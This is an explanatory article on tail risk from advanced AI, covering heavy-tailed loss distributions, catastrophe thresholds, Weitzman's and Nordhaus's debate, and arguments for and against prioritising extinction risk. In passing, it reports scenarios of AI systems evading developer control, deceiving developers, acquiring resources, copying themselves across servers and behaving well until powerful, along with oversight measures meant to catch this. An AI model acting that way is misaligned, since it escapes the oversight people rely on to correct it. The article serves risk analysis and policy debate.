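# Tail risk from advanced AI: autonomy, oversight and the range of outcomes

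## What tail risk means and how it is measured

Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from rare, very large harms. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) took the term from finance, where analysts plot an investment's possible gains and losses as a curve. The thin far end of the curve, its tail, holds the losses that could ruin a bank or a pension fund. Most harms from AI systems today are frequent and limited, such as voice-cloning fraud, unfair loan refusals and leaks of private files. The tail holds much larger harms, none of which AI has caused so far, such as a pandemic from a virus that someone designed with AI help, or humans permanently losing control over their future.

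Researchers disagree about how much rare, very large harms should count in judging the risks of AI. Some think these harms should come first. Others disagree, either because nobody can estimate them well or because focusing on them draws effort away from harms already under way. A third group thinks the main danger builds up gradually and will not look like a rare event. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about values, but a surprising amount of it depends on the arithmetic of averages.

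### Describing a range of losses

A loss distribution assigns a probability to every possible size of harm over a stated period. The length of the period matters because a disaster with a 0.1% chance each year has about a 9.5% chance of happening at least once in a century, if the years are independent.

The survival function, S(x), gives the chance that the loss exceeds x. A quantile does the inverse and gives the loss for a stated chance, so the 99% quantile is the loss that only 1% of cases exceed. The expected loss is the average of all possible losses, weighted by their probability. Expected shortfall is the average loss in a stated fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, call it the superquantile or conditional value-at-risk. They prefer it to the quantile for heavy tails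 because a quantile shows where the worst cases begin but not how bad they get.

A distribution is heavy-tailed when its extreme values become rare more slowly than under an exponential distribution. Under an exponential distribution, every further step of one average loss divides the chance of exceeding it by about 2.7, so losses of twenty times the average practically never happen. The best-known heavy tail is the power law:

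S(x) = (m/x)^a, for losses x of at least m

Here m is the smallest loss that the law covers and a is the tail index. Doubling the size of a loss divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, whether the loss is a thousand dollars or a billion. If the tail index is 2, a quarter of the events that exceed a given loss also exceed twice that loss, and if it is 1.1, 47% do.

Real data rarely follow a power law over their whole range. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, therefore use a looser definition, S(x) = x^(-a) L(x), where L changes so slowly that only the power matters far out in the tail. Some heavy-tailed distributions have no tail index. The log-normal, for example, falls off more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law.

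### How much of the loss sits in the tail

The share of the expected loss that comes from the worst fraction p of events is p times the expected shortfall, divided by the expected loss. For a power law with an index above 1, Norton and colleagues give the expected loss as am/(a-1) and the expected shortfall as am/((a-1)p^(1/a)). Nearly everything cancels:

share of the worst fraction p = p^(1-1/a)

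Newman derives the same expression for wealth in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. He uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the tail index, so his 2.1 for American fortunes is a tail index of 1.1. At that index, the richest 20% of people hold about 86% of the wealth.

For an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the expected shortfall is 1 - ln p, and the share is p(1 - ln p). The table applies these formulas to three distributions, with losses as multiples of the expected loss.

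| | Tail index 1.1 | Tail index 2 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Loss that 1% of events exceed | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 65.8 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Share of expected loss from the largest 1% | 66% | 10% | 5.6% |
| Share from the largest 0.1% | 53% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Share from the largest one in a million | 28% | 0.1% | 0.0015% |

The row for the 99% quantile hides a large difference in risk. Its three values are close together, but the expected shortfall at index 1.1 is almost twelve times the exponential one. The median also understates the risk at index 1.1, where the typical loss is about a sixth of the average. A long run of ordinary events therefore looks reassuring until one event causes most of the total loss.

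Norton and colleagues note that when losses follow a power law, the losses above any threshold follow another power law with the same index, starting at that threshold. For an index a, those losses average a/(a-1) times the threshold, which is twice the threshold when a is 2 and eleven times when a is 1.1. If deaths from AI disasters followed a power law with index 1.1, the disasters that killed more than a million people would kill eleven million on average, ignoring the fact that the world's population is finite. Whether losses from AI follow any power law is an empirical question.

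### When the average is infinite

The expected loss of a power law is infinite when its tail index is 1 or below. The average can be calculated by dividing losses into bands, each ten times as large as the one before (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), and adding up their contributions. At index 2, events become rarer faster than they become larger, and each band adds a tenth as much to the average as the one before. At index 1.1, each band adds 79% as much, so the sum still converges, but slowly. At index 1, every band adds the same amount, and below 1, each adds more than the one before, so the sum grows without limit.

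Any real data set has a finite average, but Newman explains that if the underlying distribution has an infinite mean, the average never settles as more data are added. The largest of n events grows roughly as n^(1/a), where a is the index. At an index of 0.5, the largest event in a record ten times as long is about a hundred times as big, and that event alone raises the average about tenfold. Newman lists the sizes of wars and solar flares among the power laws with an infinite mean.

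Deaths have an upper limit, however, because no event can kill more people than are alive. Taleb and Cirillo point out that a loss with an upper limit cannot have an infinite average, even when every observation so far fits a power law with an infinite average. Limited and unlimited losses look alike in the data until an event comes near the limit. They therefore transform the data to remove the limit, fit the tail, and then reverse the transformation to get a finite "shadow" mean. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies this method to pandemic deaths.

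The ceiling makes the average finite, but rare, extreme events still strongly affect it. In one example, every event kills at least 1,000 people, the index is 0.5, and any event that would pass the ceiling counts as exactly 8 billion deaths. Half of all events then kill fewer than 4,000 people, but the average is about 5.7 million deaths. Half of that average comes from the roughly 1 in 2,800 events that kill everybody. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than 8 billion deaths, because it also rules out all later generations, will set a higher ceiling and get a larger average from the same data.

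### The thresholds in use

A catastrophe is harm above a stated threshold, and these thresholds vary widely. California's law on developers of the most advanced AI models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident involving one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that accumulates over many small incidents, however large the total.

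OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines catastrophe as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse.

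A probability of "catastrophe" means little without the threshold that defines it. The survey's threshold is 20,000 times California's in people but only 100 times in money, which works out to 20 million dollars per victim in California and 100,000 dollars per death in the survey. A disaster that killed 5,000 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition but well short of catastrophic in the survey, while a cyberattack that cost 120 billion dollars and killed nobody would be catastrophic in the survey but probably below OpenAI's threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of comparing different harms within their own scale, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

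Existential catastrophe lies above all these figures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. Human extinction means that no humans remain alive. Irreversible collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may remain numerous and prosperous.

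Deaths alone are not enough to compare these endpoints. A catastrophe could kill billions and leave survivors who recover, while disempowerment could happen without any deaths. To place the endpoints on one loss distribution, someone has to judge how bad each is relative to the others, and statistical methods cannot replace that judgment. A claim that a loss is permanent also needs separate evidence, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years might still recover later. Because the endpoints overlap, adding their probabilities can overstate the chance that at least one occurs. If extinction had a chance of 1%, collapse 2% and disempowerment 4%, the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 4% to 7%.

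### Rare behaviour and rare outcomes

Researchers use "tail risk" to mean either a rare behaviour of a model, such as giving dangerous instructions once in a million queries, or a rare outcome for society, such as a catastrophe within five years. The behaviour can occur without leading to the outcome. A model that answers 100 million queries a day and misbehaves once in a million does so a hundred times a day, but all hundred cases may cause no harm, because a filter catches them or the user never acts on the answer.

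A chain of events connects a model's behaviour to the eventual outcome. In Sienicki and Sienicki's sketch of this chain for disasters, an outcome is existential only if a hazardous process has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, the result reaches the scale of a civilisation, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence. A laboratory test that finds deception in a model supports only the start of the chain. The chain can also begin without any misbehaviour by the model, since a model that a criminal misuses may be working as its designers intended.

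California's law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a large harm, but it also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which can occur before anyone is harmed. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, which loss distribution is the right one. By contrast, a casino knows the odds of its roulette wheel, and a motor insurer can estimate the odds of an accident from millions of past ones.

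Tails are hard to estimate even with good data. Newman gives a formula for the standard error of a power-law exponent, which is equivalent to a/√n, where a is the tail index and n is the number of events. With 100 recorded events and an index of 1.5, the error is 0.15. Moving the index up or down by that much shifts the largest 1% of events' share of the total between 16% and 30%. There have been no AI catastrophes with more than a million deaths, so estimates of their probability rely on judgement. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's probabilities as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

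When an analyst is unsure which distribution losses follow, most of the estimated chance of an extreme loss can come from a model the analyst thinks is probably wrong. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that losses are exponential and gives 10% to a power law with index 1.1 and the same average. The chance of a loss above ten times the average is about 1 in 22,000 under the exponential and 1 in 176 under the power law. Weighting the two by the analyst's confidence gives roughly 1 in 1,600, and 93% of that chance comes from the power law. For even larger losses, the exponential contributes practically nothing. The economist Martin Weitzman based a theorem about climate catastrophe on a related effect. The effect is a reason to take unlikely heavy-tailed models seriously, but it also makes the estimate depend mainly on the 10%, for which the analyst may have little basis.

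### Autonomy, oversight and reachable outcomes

Why would anyone expect AI in particular to have a long tail? The usual answer involves three terms that need fixed meanings.

Autonomy is how much an AI system does, for how long and with what access, without a human decision in between. The term describes how a system is used and does not imply consciousness. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has little autonomy. An AI agent has more, because it plans and takes a series of actions through tools to reach a goal, checking the result of each step before going on. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the freedom that people grant a system from how reliably the system uses it, since an agent with broad permissions may still be poor at long tasks.

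Oversight means understanding what an AI system does and being able to stop, correct or reverse it in time. An engineer who reads the logs on Monday may understand exactly how an agent emptied an account on Saturday, but too late to stop it or recover the money.

Reachable outcomes are the states of the world that a system could bring about with its abilities, access, time and permissions. An agent with ten minutes and write access to one folder can tidy the folder or ruin its contents. With a company's payment credentials and a weekend, the same model can run the payroll or bankrupt the company. The set of reachable outcomes includes both good and bad ones, but not their probabilities. Expanding the set makes larger losses possible, but their likelihood depends on how the system behaves and who is monitoring it.

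### What it means for a tail to dominate

The claim that the tail dominates the risk from AI can mean any of three things, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

People who emphasize tail risk may mean that the tail carries most of the expected loss. Once losses are on a common scale, whether this is true depends on their distribution, not on anyone's values. For example, the largest 1% of events carry most of the expected loss at a tail index of 1.1, but not at an index of 2.

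People who say the tail dominates expected loss may mean that it should get the most resources. Saeri and colleagues cite the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 for the rule that organisations should allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Under that rule, a tail with 66% of the expected loss gets 66% of the effort. But the same effort does not reduce every risk equally. Suppose the expected loss is 100 units, 66 of them in the tail, and a given budget could cut either the tail by 1% or the routine harms by 10%. Spending it on the tail would save 0.66 units, compared with 3.4 for routine harms. The budget would be better spent on routine harms, even though the tail accounts for most of the expected loss. The opposite could as easily be true if people had neglected the tail for so long that the first cheap precautions reduced it a great deal.

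Or they may mean that the chance of some outcomes must stay below a limit, whatever the benefits. Such a rule might forbid any system with more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing extinction, even if it could cure many diseases. The rule doesn't depend on the tail's share of the expected loss, so it could block a project where that share is tiny and permit one where it is large. It does require an estimate of the chance of extinction, which is the hardest number to estimate under deep uncertainty. Setting the limit at zero would avoid the need for an estimate, but hardly any decision about a powerful technology, including a decision to do without it, could meet that standard.

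## The case for putting rare catastrophes first

People who would put rare catastrophes first mostly argue from the expected loss. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner made the case in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, quotes Posner's definition of a catastrophe as a very unlikely event that would do "a harm so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. Posner thought the low and often unknown probability of such events was among the things that "baffle efforts at responding rationally to them". Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord are the best-known philosophers who defend the view, and both stress the future that humanity would lose by going extinct.

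AI researchers have made this argument about their own field. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues warn that people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems that pursue goals on their own. Such systems might acquire money, win over decision-makers and copy themselves across the world's servers, and the result could be "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". The researchers write that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They argue that this preparation doesn't require neglecting present harms, because present and future risks often have similar causes and remedies.

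### The expected-loss argument

A disaster with a 50% chance of killing one million people has an expected death toll of 500,000. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 16,000 chance of extinction has the same expected toll, so any higher chance of extinction is a larger expected loss.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Compared with the smaller disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 160 times |
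| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 16 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1.6 times |
| 1 in 16,000 | 500,000 | equal |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | about a sixth |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | about a sixtieth |

The break-even chance of extinction depends on the alternative. Against a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people, which has an expected toll of 10 million, it rises to 1 in 800. It falls if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. If extinction is 100 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, the break-even chance in the original comparison is 1 in 1.6 million.

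Nobody knows the chance of extinction precisely, and an estimate that someone thinks is probably wrong can again dominate their average. Someone who is 90% sure that the chance is 1 in a million, but gives a 10% weight to its being 1 in 100, has an average of about 1 in 1,000, sixteen times the break-even figure. To get below break-even, they would have to give the higher estimate a weight of less than about 0.6%. A sceptic who rejects the argument because extinction is very unlikely therefore has to be very sure that it is.

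### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman's theorem deals with a harder version of the problem, in which people don't know how widely the possible outcomes are spread. He asked how much consumption (goods and services) society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit for people about two centuries from now. The poorer those people might be, the more that unit is worth, so this amount reflects how much possible disasters should influence present decisions.

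He assumed that an extra unit is worth c^(-r) to someone whose consumption is c, where r measures aversion to risk. In his examples r is 2, so an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen by 90%. Let y be the logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set at 1. If y follows a normal distribution and people know its spread, very low values are so improbable that the price is finite.

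People have to estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data. The true spread may be larger than the estimate, so a forecast has to average over all the spreads that fit the data. For a normal distribution, this average is a Student-t distribution, whose tail is a power law. With ten observations and a known mean, the chance of an outcome more than five estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3,700. If people knew the spread exactly, the chance would be 1 in 3.5 million. More observations make the tail thinner, but it is still a power law for any finite number.

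Lower values of y are worse but rarer. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, describes a race in the extreme tail between how fast the probabilities fall and how fast the damage grows. With ten observations again, an estimated standard deviation of 1 and r at 2, going from y = -20 to y = -21 divides the probability density by about 1.7 but multiplies the worth of a unit by 7.4. Each further step down adds more than four times as much to the average as the one before, so the price is infinite.

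At y = -20, however, consumption is two-billionths of today's, and everybody would already have starved. Weitzman therefore sets a floor, the level of consumption at which civilisation ends, and derives it from v, the value implied by what people would pay to avoid a risk of death. If v is 100, which roughly matches economists' estimates for an individual life, a person would give up 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Weitzman thinks v is presumably much larger for civilisation as a whole, but he can't say how large. The dismal theorem is that as v increases without limit, so does the price, however much data people have collected.

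The assumed cap on the loss then largely determines the answer. When r is 2, Weitzman's assumptions lead to a simple formula for the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a chance q that civilisation ends:

share = qv/(1 + qv)

He works out one case, with q at 0.5% and v at 1,000, and gets 83%. The formula gives the other figures in the table.

| Chance that civilisation ends | v = 100 | v = 1,000 | v = 10,000 |
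|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 16,000 | 0.6% | 5.9% | 38% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

At 1 in 16,000, the right amount to spend ranges from a small tax to more than a third of all consumption, and no data set can show which column is correct.

The theorem also depends on what the analyst assumes before seeing any data. Weitzman starts from a power law for the spread, which does not rule out enormous values. An analyst who starts by assuming such values are much less likely gets a finite price, but its size depends on that assumption.

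Weitzman thinks the theorem matters most where people have little to go on, either from past cases or from theory. Scientists know something about the orbits of asteroids and how often they have hit the Earth. He argues that natural selection has already tried countless mutations similar to those in genetically modified crops. He lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen other possible catastrophes but does not analyse them. People seem to have little to go on with advanced AI, since there are no past catastrophes to learn from and no accepted theory of how much damage such systems could do.

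### Nordhaus's reply and Weitzman's answer

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, accepted that Weitzman had raised an important point but thought his conditions seldom hold. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) calls them "limited". In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) sets out a simplified version. Suppose the chance that consumption falls to 1/x of its normal level shrinks as x^(-a), where a is the tail index, and the loss of welfare grows as x^(r-1). The expected loss is then infinite only if r is at least 1 + a, so a heavy tail alone does not make it infinite.

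To estimate the index, Nordhaus collected data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in about 11% of the ten-year periods. The index was about 4.2 for these declines and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. With an index of 3, the expected loss would be infinite only if r, the measure of risk aversion, were 4 or more, which he considers higher than people's normal risk aversion. Even with an index of 2.4, r would have to be at least 3.4.

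These figures are evidence against an infinite loss, though they come from national disasters. A country at war can still import food and receive aid, but a worldwide collapse would leave nobody outside to help. Nordhaus also notes that he and Weitzman apply the heavy tail to different quantities. Weitzman's power law describes the logarithm of consumption, which gives consumption itself a much heavier tail than any in Nordhaus's version.

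Nordhaus has three further objections:

- Weitzman's basic measure of welfare falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society that used it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.
- The uncertain quantity may have a physical limit. Using 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core, he argues that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. With such a limit, the expected loss is finite.
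- The theorem says nothing about what any policy could achieve. If nobody can stop the largest asteroids, they may account for most of the expected loss and still have no bearing on what people should do.

The third objection matters most for AI because it applies however large the expected loss is. Nordhaus concludes that nobody has yet found a "loaded gun", a real case in which considering ever more extreme events keeps changing the answer. He still thinks other possibilities deserve careful attention, including exotic ones such as "robotic enslavement".

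Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered the first version of this criticism. He agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount to prevent a catastrophe. Any cap removes the infinity, but the result is still a large number that depends on the details of the cap. A limit on temperature doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody knows how much harm the highest temperatures would do. Weitzman later pointed out that under a standard damage formula, 10°C of warming would cost only 19% of world output. An economy growing by 2% a year for two centuries would then be 44 times its present size instead of 55. He finds this estimate unconvincing but admits he has no objective figure to replace it.

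His other argument is about what to do when experts disagree. If one expert says that a house needs fire insurance and an equally credible one says that it doesn't, the owner should lean towards buying it, because an uninsured fire would cost far more than an unnecessary premium. He applies the same reasoning to climate change. He fits a power law and a normal distribution to the same two facts, an even chance that doubled carbon dioxide causes more than 3°C of warming and a 15% chance that it causes more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 1.4% under the power law and 7 in 10 million under the normal distribution. Someone who finds the two equally plausible should put the chance at about 0.7%, which is half the power-law figure and 10,000 times the normal-distribution figure.

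Nordhaus is right that an infinite expected loss requires special assumptions, but Weitzman is right that the expected loss can be very large without them. Weitzman concedes that his reasoning favours stronger action on climate change but does not show how much stronger. Applied to AI, his reasoning does not establish the probability of catastrophe, but it gives a reason not to treat that probability as zero just because it is small and poorly measured.

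### Losses that nobody can repair

After most disasters, people investigate, compensate the victims and change the rules. After an extinction, nobody is left to do this, and after a permanent loss of control, people may understand exactly what went wrong and be unable to correct it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) warns that if people wait for more advanced systems before acting, it may be too late.

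Whether to test an AI system before launching it can depend on whether people could recover from a failure. Suppose a new system would be worth 10 units a year for ten years, but there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe and does 50 units of damage a year. A one-year test would reveal any fault. If people can switch the system off after a bad first year, launching now is worth 92.5 units on average (95% of 100, minus 5% of 50), while testing first is worth 85.5 because it gives up a year of benefits. But if nobody can switch the system off and the damage continues for twenty years, launching now is worth only 45 units, and testing first is better because it is still worth 85.5.

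The example assumes that the test works. If a year of testing revealed nothing, the delay would bring no benefit to offset its drawbacks. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports delay only when people can use the time to learn something or to build better protection.

In the debate over climate policy, Nordhaus thought people might be able to change course once they saw how bad the warming was going to be. Weitzman replied that about 35% of the carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after a century and 20% after a thousand years, so a clear warning could come too late. By contrast, people can delete a computer program in seconds if they control every copy. For AI, the argument depends on whether people could lose that control, or come to rely on a system so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm.

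Caution can also cause irreversible losses. Weitzman acknowledges that money spent on clean energy may turn out to be partly wasted, and that money cannot be recovered. A medicine delayed by five years cannot help patients who die waiting for it. Defenders of the view can answer that such losses are real but limited, while extinction would end medicine altogether. Whether that answer succeeds depends on how likely extinction is and how much the delay reduces that likelihood.

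### Are the probabilities tiny?

Critics object that this reasoning multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, which decision theorists regard as a problem in its own right. Defenders usually reply that the probabilities are not tiny. At a 1% chance of extinction, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, without counting future people. At one in a billion, it is 8, and extinction would have to be 62,500 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive to match the smaller disaster. Putting extinction first therefore requires unusual views about future generations only if its probability is tiny.

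Bengio and colleagues don't estimate the probability of human extinction from AI, although most published surveys of experts and forecasters put it well above 1 in 16,000. They argue instead from how a catastrophe might happen. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and the researchers think this could happen this decade or next. Nobody knows how to make sure that such systems pursue the goals their developers intended. Competition pushes companies, governments and armed forces to hand over decisions to AI systems and cut back on expensive human checks, so the systems could gain influence without having to seize it. None of these steps requires a freak accident, but the chance that all of them occur and end in extinction could still be small.

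Hendrycks and colleagues describe a different route, in which a terrorist uses AI to make a virus. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people. As an illustration, if each of them had a 1 in 10 million chance of releasing a pathogen in a given year, the total chance would be 0.3% a year. If AI made ten times as many people capable, it would be about 3%. This calculation assumes that the newcomers are as likely to attack as the existing experts and that vaccines and surveillance don't improve. It also covers only the chance of a release, and a release could fall far short of causing extinction.

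The defenders add that a long period without disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. The commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Even if the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, there would be about a 45% chance of avoiding one for eighty years. By the same reasoning, a few years without an AI catastrophe do little to show whether the annual chance is 1% or one in a million. Near misses are better evidence, but only if somebody can judge how close they came to disaster.

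### What the argument needs

The case depends first on whether the chance of extinction, or of something comparably bad, exceeds the break-even figure for whatever danger people would otherwise work on over the same period. If it doesn't, the argument works only if we count future generations and assume that the future will be long and fairly safe once the present danger has passed. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that assumption.

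The case for putting rare catastrophes first holds only if the worst outcomes would be permanent and would arrive before people could learn from smaller ones. If harm from AI grew step by step, with disasters that killed hundreds and then thousands, governments would have time to respond. The case for acting early is much stronger if losses are heavy-tailed, because the worst event may then be many times larger than anything before it. It is stronger still if AI systems gain autonomy faster than people learn to oversee them, since people need oversight to reverse mistakes.

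Finally, the case for putting rare catastrophes first holds only if precautions work. Bengio and colleagues admit that they don't know whether technical research can solve the main safety problems in time. If spending a third of AI research budgets on safety lowered the chance of extinction by less than 1 in 16,000, it would save fewer lives on average than preventing the smaller disaster outright.

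## The case against putting rare catastrophes first

Critics attack different parts of the expected-loss argument. Some say nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for companies and governments to control it by ordinary means. David Thorstad argues that preventing extinction is worth much less than its defenders think, and his objection gets stronger as the risk gets higher. Still others complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms already under way.

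### Can anyone estimate the probability?

The best-known case against probability estimates of AI catastrophe is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a forecaster can defend a probability only by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a theory, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement.

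Motor insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of earlier drivers. The estimate might change by 20% depending on which earlier drivers they use, but that is accurate enough to set a premium. Statisticians call such a comparison group a reference class. For extinction from AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases shows whether people will build AI far more capable than themselves, or whether they would lose control of it. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, but they think extinction from AI is much less like any past event than a war or a revolution is.

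Theory can sometimes make up for missing data, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. AI has no equivalent, because the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it. Some forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far shakier than asteroid physics, and it doesn't help estimate whether people would lose control of AI.

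That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a fairly high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a fairly low one among experienced forecasters.

It would take a very large number of forecasts for track records to show whose estimates of small probabilities to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%. They answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a forecast and the result, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, it would take about a hundred million.

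So many forecasts are needed because the forecasters differ on only 1% of the questions, and only slightly on those. If the second forecaster's minimum probability is e, the first forecaster's average advantage is proportional to e² under the logarithmic score and e³ under the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of that advantage, so it is about 1/e⁴ or 1/e⁶ respectively.

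However, the result depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under the logarithmic score. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 are enough. Someone who kept giving a 1% chance to independent one-in-a-million events would look badly wrong after 300 questions, because their forecasts implied a 95% chance that at least one event would happen, and almost certainly none would have. People can therefore detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events when there are many such events to check. Skill at forecasting floods or bank failures may not carry over to AI, however, so the scoring argument mostly reduces to the problem that AI catastrophes lack a reference class.

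Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. If a group of election forecasters always favoured the incumbent, the bias would be obvious after a few elections, but extinction forecasts can't be checked against past results in this way.

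Their conclusion is about government policy, and they don't object to academics or companies making these forecasts. They argue that when a government limits people's freedom, for example by banning the release of AI models that anyone can download, it has to justify this to the people affected, and that a number nobody can explain is a poor justification.

The best reply is that uncertainty doesn't favour inaction. No reference class supports a very low probability either, and a government that takes no precautions is relying on the risk being low or the precautions being useless. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about something without precedent. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus adds that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable,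 since others can see who has been right about AI progress. This accountability works best for near-term milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think are worth forecasting.

They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. By the same logic, the policies should also work well if the risk is high. The objection is a good reason not to base a sweeping ban on one person's estimate of 10%, but it doesn't show that the true risk is below the break-even chance of 1 in 16,000 calculated earlier.

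### Will ordinary controls be enough?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect people to stay in control of AI. They call AI "normal" because they expect its effects to take decades and people to shape them. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that the effects will be small.

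"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods from the products built on them and from people's use of those products. A new method can appear suddenly, but companies must then build something useful with it and reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and jobs. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using AI that generates text or images, but that use made up at most 3.5% of working hours.

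Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic built a tool to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help give an early warning. Failures like this, and the regulations that follow them, make organisations cautious.

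The same caution underlies their answer to a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They argue that nobody would give such a system that much power, because it would fail tests long before then. If its owner asked it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, it might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and the owner would shut it down. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would be harder to catch. They treat this kind of deception as an important engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it.

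Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can supervise an AI system without trusting its values or approving its every action. Companies can give an agent only the access it needs for the task, monitor it for unusual behaviour, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing part of human work.

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. For example, email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They think it would be hard to enforce and would leave many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could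 affect all those products. They would also cautiously encourage open models, though they admit this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

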